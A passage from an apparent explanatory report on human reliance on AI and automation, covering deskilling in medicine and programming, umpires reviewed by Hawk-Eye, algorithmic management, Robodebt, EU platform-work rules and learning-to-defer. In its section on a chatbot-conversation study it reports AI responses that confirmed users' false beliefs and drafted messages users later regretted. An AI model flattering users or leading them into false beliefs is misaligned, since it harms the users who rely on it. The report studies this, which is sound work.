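where *e* is the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check corrects it, *L* is the loss this would prevent, *c* is the cost of the check and *h* is the expected harm from overturning right answers by mistake.

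For the doctor who spends two minutes on a scan, *e* is 1% and *d* is 60%. If she never overturns a right answer, a check is worth doing when an error would be worse than losing about five and a half hours of her time. A missed tumour is far worse than that, but a slightly inaccurate measurement that the next test will correct may not be. If she does overturn right answers, even a check that takes no time can do harm, as the selective doctor's checks did once the software was 99% accurate.

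By this standard, Shaw and Nave's participants were partly justified. In the first experiment, people with access to the AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without it. They also had no reason to expect a well-known chatbot to be wrong half the time. But they were too confident in the results, and answers to such puzzles are often easy to check. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle.

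Skipping a check is hardest to excuse when the check is easy and the stakes are high. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up six cases would have taken little time, and a false citation can harm both the client and the lawyer.

Misjudging *e* is probably the more common mistake. A doctor who estimates the software's error rate from the errors she has noticed will underestimate it, and the less she checks, the more she will underestimate it. Her estimate may also be out of date. Suppose a new scanner cuts the software's accuracy from 99% to 90%. If she carefully reads 30 scans chosen at random, she has an 84% chance of finding at least one error, compared with about 17% before the change. The formula leaves out the benefit of noticing such a change, because it values each check only for the error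 it might correct. A few regular checks can therefore be worthwhile even if each one seems not to be on its own.

The formula also doesn't specify whose time and risk to count. The doctor saves two minutes when she skips reading a scan, but the patient bears most of the risk, so a choice that makes sense for the doctor may be a bad one overall. Her colleagues may also be relying on her. Unless the hospital knows that she no longer reads routine scans, it will keep counting her signature as a second reading of every scan. Once it knows, it can ask someone else to check a sample or decide to accept the risk.

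## What do people lose when they rely on a machine for long?

A doctor who has just started skimming routine scans could still read them properly if asked, but after a year of skimming, that may no longer be true. She may have lost some of her ability to spot a faint fracture, which is deskilling. Or she may spot fractures as well as ever but no longer think of the diagnosis as hers to make, which is closer to what Bryant calls digital docility.

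When a doctor misses a fracture because she accepted the software's wrong answer, the hospital's records suggest a lapse of attention, even if she has lost the skill to read the scan or has stopped questioning the software. To find the cause, the hospital could switch off the software, give her the scan again and warn her that the software missed something. A doctor who was only distracted will find the fracture, while one who has lost the skill will still miss it. A doctor who has stopped questioning the software may also find it, but she wouldn't have looked without the warning and will go back to accepting the software's answers the next day. A quieter shift would help the distracted doctor, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill or the willingness to question the software.

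### From social docility to digital docility

The economist Herbert Simon used "docile" in its dictionary sense, "disposed to be taught". According to McMillan (2016) in *On docility*, he took the idea from a 1932 book by the psychologist E. C. Tolman and brought it into the study of organisations in 1947. Simon (1990) argues in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* that docility usually helps people, because nobody can test more than a fraction of what they need to know. People avoid hot stoves without touching one, and believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without reading the medical evidence. Someone who examined every piece of advice before accepting it would lose much of the benefit of being taught.

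Accepting advice unexamined also has a cost. Along with useful skills, a society can teach people to make sacrifices for others, and Simon calls this a "tax" on docility. In his model, docile people have *d* more children on average because of what they learn, and *c* fewer because of the sacrifices. Everyone benefits equally from other people's sacrifices, so that benefit cancels out, and the docile person's net advantage is

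*d* − *c*.

Docility spreads as long as *d* is larger than *c*. A docile person can't accept only the useful lessons, because she can't reliably tell them from the ones that harm her.

The teacher in this argument could be a machine. Someone who knows little about tax law may well do better by following good software than by trusting her own judgment. But Simon's docile people learn skills they can later use on their own, like a child who learns to cook from her parents. A person who asks a chatbot what to do at every step may have to ask again the next day, so she benefits only while she has the chatbot.

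Simon's tax also has a limit, because if a society demands too much, docile people have fewer children than everyone else and docility dies out. That protection takes generations to work, whereas a company can change its chatbot's recommendations overnight. *Simon's Selection Theory* (Knudsen, 2002) identifies another critical assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals. Long-standing customs have at least survived some testing, and people usually hear from parents, teachers and friends who disagree with one another. A new AI model has no such history, and a mistake in it can reach all its users at once.

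Bryant thinks people will surrender to digital systems partly because the systems offer more choices than anyone can compare, and he warns that powerful actors may encourage this deliberately. He fears that people can lose control while still feeling in charge. If so, asking them whether they feel in control won't reveal much. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the face they found most attractive and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and went on to explain a choice they hadn't made.

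### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

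Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. In the three months before it arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

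The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter could explain the fall. In expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found about 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of about half.

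Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for an average of almost 28 years, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have changed how they searched the screen. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on. If that habit carried over to days when the AI was off, they would have missed growths they could still have recognised.

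*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

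| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced doctors** | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| **Norway, experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| **Norway, inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, present only while doctors still use AI for some of their work.

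The two studies asked different questions, so this isn't a clear failure to replicate. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its results for the experienced group are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two.

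Other studies have also found no deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced and the strongest detectors improved faster. But growing experience over those three years could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but they evaluated only six people.

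The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in just one study, the Polish one. So it's still uncertain whether AI erodes an experienced doctor's skill, and there is little reason to think that any loss is permanent. A temporary loss would still matter to a patient examined when the software is off.

### Skills that never form

Relying on a machine may keep a beginner from ever acquiring a skill that an experienced doctor could lose. The experimental evidence is stronger for the effect on beginners.

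Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. But on a later exam taken unaided, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, so practice scores were a poor guide to what students had learned. The tutor's design prevented most of this harm to learning.

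Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults learning at work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, and half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

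The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also the skill a programmer most needs to supervise an AI that writes code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
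|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then had it write the code** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Had it write code, then asked questions about the code** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

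The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The groups are also very small. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how long the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which do more of the work without the user having to think of a question.

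In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to practise without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot that warned them not to. Paid online workers have an obvious reason to save time, so this doesn't prove that they were dependent on AI.

An employer may not be able to see who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that one programmer can use AI to replace practice and another to support it, and both can produce the same work. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which users reached two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the competitions admitting people who had used AI to support practice and excluding those who had used it to replace practice. The study is observational,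 so other differences between the two groups could have contributed.

### Handing over personal decisions

A quiz can reveal a missing skill but not an unwillingness to decide. For that, the largest body of evidence comes from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead users in any of these directions:

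- towards false beliefs, as when the AI confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them;
- towards value judgments that aren't their own, as when a user lets the AI rule on who is right in a quarrel;
- towards actions that don't fit their values, as when a user sends messages to a partner that the AI has written word for word.

The researchers called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what a user values. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

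Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In about one in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

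In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, and in these cases they often expressed regret. Users seem to have marked the AI down only once they recognised the harm, which fits the earlier evidence on short-sighted ratings.

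In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in the AI, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

Some transcripts closely fit Bryant's idea of digital docility. Users asked what to say at every step of a courtship, or whether to shower or eat first, and seldom objected to the answer. But the researchers examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person over time. The study therefore shows that some people hand over decisions, but not that using AI made them more inclined to do so or less able to decide alone.

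### How the loss stays hidden

A hospital could miss both deskilling and docility for years if it measured only how well its doctors perform with the software. The selective doctor described earlier accepts 97% of the software's right answers and catches 60% of its errors. Suppose that after some years she catches only 30% of the errors, but has also become so hesitant that she never overturns a right answer. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, accepting more right answers could offset missing more errors, so her measured performance might barely change.

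| | Accuracy, software 90% right | Accuracy, software 70% right | Overrides per 1,000 scans, software 90% right | Overrides per 1,000 scans, software 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selective doctor** | 93.3% | 85.9% | 87 | 201 |
| **Same doctor, partly deskilled** | 93.0% | 79.0% | 30 | 90 |
| **Docile doctor** | 90.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 |

The doctor has lost half her ability to catch the software's errors, but her results barely change while the software is 90% accurate. The loss becomes harmful only when the software gets worse, for instance after the hospital installs a new scanner.

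A doctor's overrides can warn the hospital that the software has become less accurate. If its accuracy falls to 70%, the selective doctor's overrides more than double, and somebody may ask why. The partly deskilled doctor's overrides also rise, which still gives some warning. But a doctor who has lost the skill completely overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate, so her total stays the same however bad the software becomes. The docile doctor never overrides it. If her colleagues have changed in the same way, or learned to read scans with the software already running, the hospital will get no warning until patients come back with untreated fractures.

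Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore propose tracking a person's unaided performance separately:

drift = (unaided performance now − unaided performance earlier) / time between the two tests.

A team's results can improve while this number is negative. The framework was tested only in a simplified computer simulation, so it offers a way to measure the problem but no evidence of how common the problem is.

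### When dependence is harmless

Losing a skill isn't always worth preventing. Many people who use calculators have become slow at long division, and few people in modern cities could grow their own food. They depend on tools and other people's work, and live better for it. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They count deskilling as disempowering only if people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Cavalli goes further and argues that complete independence is a fantasy because people's surroundings always shape their choices. He thinks it's more useful to ask which surroundings give people more control.

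Having people work without the machine to stay in practice can also lead to worse results. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If both this gain and the six-point loss when doctors work without AI are real, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. The Polish centres used it in 53%, which would mean a net gain of about 1.5 points despite the deskilling. However, some later studies of routine practice found no benefit from AI, in which case the deskilling would produce a net loss.

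Dependence becomes dangerous if the aid can be withdrawn. Calculators are cheap and many companies make them, but a hospital's diagnostic software may come from a single supplier that can raise its price, retire the product or suffer an outage. The hospital would then need doctors who can work without the software. A backup system would also help, if it didn't fail at the same time.

Dependence is also risky when the aid can fail without its user noticing. A calculator with a flat battery shows a blank screen, so its user knows to do something else, but diagnostic software that has become less accurate produces marks that look the same as before. A person can safely depend on such a system only if somebody else can detect its errors, which may be why few patients worry that they can't read their own scans.

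Finally, the aid may serve someone else's interests. A company that runs a shopping assistant, for example, may earn more when customers buy the expensive television. In Simon's terms, the company can raise *c* while customers notice only *d*. People also depend on human experts whose interests differ from theirs. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors control patients' access to drugs and much of what patients understand about their own health, and that doctors are therefore trained in ethics and have a duty to respect patients' autonomy. Customers whose chatbot has no comparable duty need a way to check its advice against another source.

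Dependence on a machine is less likely to be harmless for a supervisor than for an ordinary user. An accountant who can't do long division can still do her job, because nobody employs her to check the calculator. But a hospital has a doctor review scans partly to notice when the software is wrong, so if she can no longer do that, the hospital has lost one of its reasons for the review.

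## What happens when machines supervise people's work?

A hospital that no longer trusts its doctors to check the software could reverse the roles. A doctor would read each scan first, and the software would overrule her if it disagreed strongly enough. She might then read more carefully, or she might learn which answers the software doesn't overrule. If the hospital criticised her more for missed fractures than for unnecessary tests, she might start calling every doubtful scan abnormal.

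Signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception, distinguishes a person's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell one kind of case from another, such as a fracture from a shadow. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she gives one answer instead of the other. Better sensitivity can help her miss fewer fractures and also mistake fewer shadows for fractures, while a shift in her criterion alone reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Sport provides some of the clearest evidence on which of these changes when machines review people's decisions, because cameras record where the ball went.

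### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

In 2006, top tennis tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, settled each challenge in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls in 109 men's matches before this change with those in 589 matches after it. Broadcasters had already been using Hawk-Eye, so the researchers could tell which of the earlier calls were wrong. They treated its readings as correct, although its average error is 3.6 mm.

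Before the change, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of the line. Afterwards, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, allowing for differences such as the ball's speed and distance from the line. This fall of about 8% could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in rallies, where the error rate fell by 2.3 points. On serves, which are much faster, the error rate didn't fall overall, and it rose by 7.3 points when the ball landed within 20 mm of the line.

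A larger change was in the kind of mistake umpires made. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the paper's figures imply roughly these rates:

| | Before Hawk-Eye review | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Balls just out that umpires called in** | 25% | 34% |
| **Balls just in that umpires called out** | 40% | 36% |
| **All these balls that umpires called in** | 43% | 49% |

Umpires had a reason to prefer calling a ball in. A wrong "out" stops the point, and a successful challenge can't resume it. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often infuriates one of the players. After a wrong "in", a successful challenge gives the point to the right player.

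Umpires had been calling "out" too often, so the shift towards "in" wasn't necessarily timidity. Slightly more than half of these balls were in, but before the change umpires called only 43% of them in. Afterwards, wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls were closer to balanced. It also makes sense for an unsure umpire to call "in", because a challenge can fully correct that call if it's wrong. Final results could therefore become more accurate even if the umpires' own calls on the closest balls did not, as long as players challenged the mistakes.

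The study has no comparison group. Clay-court tournaments didn't adopt the system, but umpires there can inspect the mark the ball leaves, so their incentives were already different. The shift towards calling balls in also took more than a year to emerge fully, so other changes in umpiring may have contributed.

### Estimating the cost of being overruled

In a February 2025 version of the paper, Almog and colleagues tried to infer how much umpires disliked being overruled. In their model, an umpire gets a value of 1 from a correct call and 0 from a wrong call that nobody challenges. A wrong call that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth

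1 + *c*,

where *c* is the penalty for being overruled. If *c* is 0, the umpire is as happy to be corrected as to have been right in the first place. If *c* is −1, the unpleasantness of being overruled cancels out the benefit of reaching the right result. If it is lower still, the umpire would rather have the mistake stand.

Nobody can observe *c* directly, so the researchers estimated it in two steps:

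1. They used calls from before the change to estimate how much effort it costs an umpire to see the ball accurately.
2. They used calls from after the change to find the penalties that would lead umpires with those effort costs to make the calls they made.

By this estimate, umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at about 100%, and a November 2026 revision no longer estimates the penalty. The shift in calls is therefore much better established than the size of the penalty behind it. Even a precise estimate of *c* wouldn't isolate embarrassment, because it would also include the umpire's dislike of replaying a point.

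### Baseball umpires and the machine's strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. By 24 August, players had challenged 8,447 calls, and the system had overturned 53.6% of them.

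Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, compared umpires' calls in 2026 with the trend from the previous 11 seasons. They estimated where each umpire's strike zone ended (the umpire's criterion) and how sharply calls switched from strike to ball at that edge (the umpire's sensitivity). In 2026, the edge moved closer to the machine's zone than the trend predicted, but its sharpness stayed on trend.

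Baseball also adopted a new definition of the strike zone that season, so umpires may have been adapting to the new rule as well as to the threat of correction. Some deference to the machine is desirable in baseball because it applies the league's official zone. Doctors have less reason to defer to diagnostic software, which can be wrong about whether a bone is broken.

After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the adjustment by the start of the umpire's next game, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Umpires received feedback only on the calls that players challenged, and players left many mistakes unchallenged. Feedback on every call might teach umpires more, but Lee and colleagues couldn't test this.

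### Writing for an AI grader

Before Hawk-Eye, nobody reviewed tennis umpires' line calls on these courts, so the study can't separate the effect of a machine supervisor from the effect of having any supervisor. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) compared AI and human supervisors directly. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, and told them that either a graduate student or ChatGPT would grade the captions. Workers earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

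People who expected an AI grader wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for the others. But among captions of the same length, theirs were slightly worse, whether humans or an AI graded them. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging by how often they pasted in text. Tool use doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

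An employer might still choose the AI. Grading all the captions with it cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three graduate students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each. But the experiment lasted little more than an hour per person, so it doesn't show how people behave when an AI grades them for years.

### Software as a manager

Many employers already use software to do part of a manager's job, a practice known as algorithmic management. The OECD lists 15 uses, grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The management scholars Kellogg, Valentine and Christin describe six mechanisms of control. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending what they do, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding them. A delivery app, for example, can use all six by limiting which jobs a courier sees, suggesting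 a route, logging her speed, scoring her, giving her work to somebody else and offering her bonuses.

An OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States found that 90% of American firms and 79% of European ones use algorithmic management tools, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*. These figures include software that only draws up schedules. Tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

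*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of managers, who generally thought that algorithmic management tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that the software's logic was hard to follow and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. The people whose work the software directs might have answered differently.

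Software can be useful when it stops people from making bad changes. The tennis paper describes research at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose category managers can suggest discounts based on what they know about trends. Their good changes helped, but their bad ones cancelled out the benefit. An algorithm that predicted and blocked the bad changes could have kept the gains. This is more promising than the caps on overrides considered earlier, which would restrict good and bad judges alike. However, it only works if the algorithm can tell which changes are bad.

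Closer monitoring has mixed effects on effort. In a field experiment at call centres, many workers shirked less when they were more likely to be caught. But in another experiment, monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort. Workers may also use their remaining discretion to protect themselves. Lee and colleagues cite Rahman's study of people rated by a platform's opaque algorithm. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform.

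A wrong rating matters most when the worker's income depends on it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps and can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates their account. Workers who lose their accounts need someone who can examine the decision and has the power to reverse it.

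### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government automatically compared welfare records with tax records and demanded repayment from people it thought it had overpaid. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each.

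The central mistake was income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year, and the scheme spread each total evenly across the fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

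Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and receives benefits for the remaining 16. Her $13,000 in earnings averages $500 over 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid by $200 in each of the 16 fortnights and bill her $3,200, although she owed nothing.

Before Robodebt, welfare staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Their work supplied evidence of when people had earned their money, which the scheme's calculation lacked. The scheme largely removed these investigations and left recipients to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the average usually stood.

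Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, writes in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he warned ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, as early as 2016. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled against income averaging many times. But its first-tier rulings were unpublished and settled only the case in question, and the government didn't appeal against them to a level where a decision would have drawn more attention. The government could therefore lose a case and keep averaging everyone else's income. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to stop the scheme.

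The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020, it settled a class action, cancelled the debts based on averaging and apologised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

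### What the technology did and what officials did

A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, since the calculation was a simple division. Automation made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without anyone looking at the individual cases. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same annual totals wouldn't have solved the problem, because the totals don't show when people earned the money.

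Officials and ministers were responsible for the rest. They chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, made recipients disprove the debt, and defended the scheme after the tribunal had ruled against it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not support calculating debts this way.

Robodebt is therefore weak evidence for digital docility. Recipients, lawyers, tribunal members and a politician all questioned the system, but the people who could have stopped it kept it running. Some of them may have trusted it because it was automated, but they also had political and financial reasons to want the money.

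### The EU Platform Work Directive

The tribunal could cancel a person's debt, but it couldn't make the government stop averaging. Supervision of an automated system therefore needs a way to correct the system's rules as well as its individual decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) includes both for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Its main requirements on human oversight are:

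- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that would do similar harm.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks.
- Platforms must have enough competent, trained staff to oversee their systems. These staff must have the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not punish them for using it.
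- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

The first rule is more specific than the general duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act, but a platform could follow it without giving workers much protection. If a manager has to decide on 200 proposed suspensions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may approve nearly all of them, like the docile doctor, and the platform could still say that a human had decided. The right to a review helps only if the reviewer has time to look at the evidence and doesn't just consult the same score.

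The directive also depends on national laws, and all but four of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing them, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed with Haász's article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and about half of the other 24 were still debating legislation.

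Germany was among the countries still at an early stage. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, had recently asked the government for a draft bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). Countries that miss the deadline risk fines, but a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect. In most of the EU, a courier whose account is suspended must therefore still rely on older labour and data-protection laws. It's too early to know how often human reviewers will reverse suspensions under the new rules.

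## How should decisions be divided between people and machines?

The EU directive divides work between people and software by type of decision. Software may rate a courier, but a person has to decide whether to close the courier's account. A hospital with diagnostic software has at least four ways to divide the work, and each exposes the hospital differently to Bryant's two risks.

| Arrangement | In the hospital | Main risk |
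|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | The software proposes an answer for every scan, and nothing happens until the doctor accepts it | Dependence, if she comes to approve by habit |
| **Intervention** | The software's answer takes effect unless the doctor steps in | Dependence, because she has to notice a problem without a prompt |
| **Deferral** | A rule gives some scans to the software and the rest to the doctor | Dependence on the software for the scans it keeps, and the doctor's bias on the scans she gets |
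| **Independent judgment** | The doctor and the software each read every scan, and a second doctor reviews disagreements | The second doctor's bias, because her view settles every dispute |

Approval can also introduce bias, because it gives an overconfident doctor the most chances to overturn right answers. Independent judgment keeps her from seeing the software's answer too early, but it saves no reading time and can't catch a mistake that she and the software both make. Deferral lets her give her full attention to fewer scans, so the results depend heavily on how well the rule chooses them.

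### How a machine learns to hand over cases

The simplest rule is to give a person every case where the software's confidence is below a fixed level. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes such a system and notes that people may have information the software can't use, such as what a patient said about a fall. But a doctor won't necessarily do better when the software's confidence is low, because some scans are too faint for either to interpret.

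"Learning to defer" compares the two directly. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), by including the expert's decisions in the cost that training tries to minimise. Let *m* be the chance that the software is right about a certain type of scan, and *h* the chance that the doctor is right about it. The software should hand the scan over if

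*h* − *m* > *β*,

where *β* is the cost of the doctor's time, measured in errors. If *β* is 0.05, the hospital would accept up to five extra errors in a hundred scans to spare her from reading them. The rule follows from a cost that *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests for each deferred case, which is a fixed charge plus a penalty if the expert is wrong. It assumes that all errors are equally bad.

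Nobody knows *h* in advance, so the system has to estimate it from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag show how in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their method needs only samples of the expert's decisions and the correct answers. It trains a classifier to answer the question and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

A developer can add "ask the doctor" to the list of possible answers, alongside "fracture" and "no fracture". In training, the penalty for this answer is *β* if the doctor was right about that scan and 1 + *β* if she was wrong. Counting errors directly makes training difficult, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and much of the research concerns which substitutes best divide cases between the doctor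 and the model.

Because the classifier and the rejector learn together, the software can be poor at scans the doctor reads well, and training can focus on the others. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three types, and *β* is 0.05.

| Type of scan | Number | Software right | Doctor right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear image** | 700 | 98% | 95% | Software |
| **Faint image** | 200 | 77% | 70% | Software |
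| **Old injury in the same place** | 100 | 60% | 90% | Doctor |

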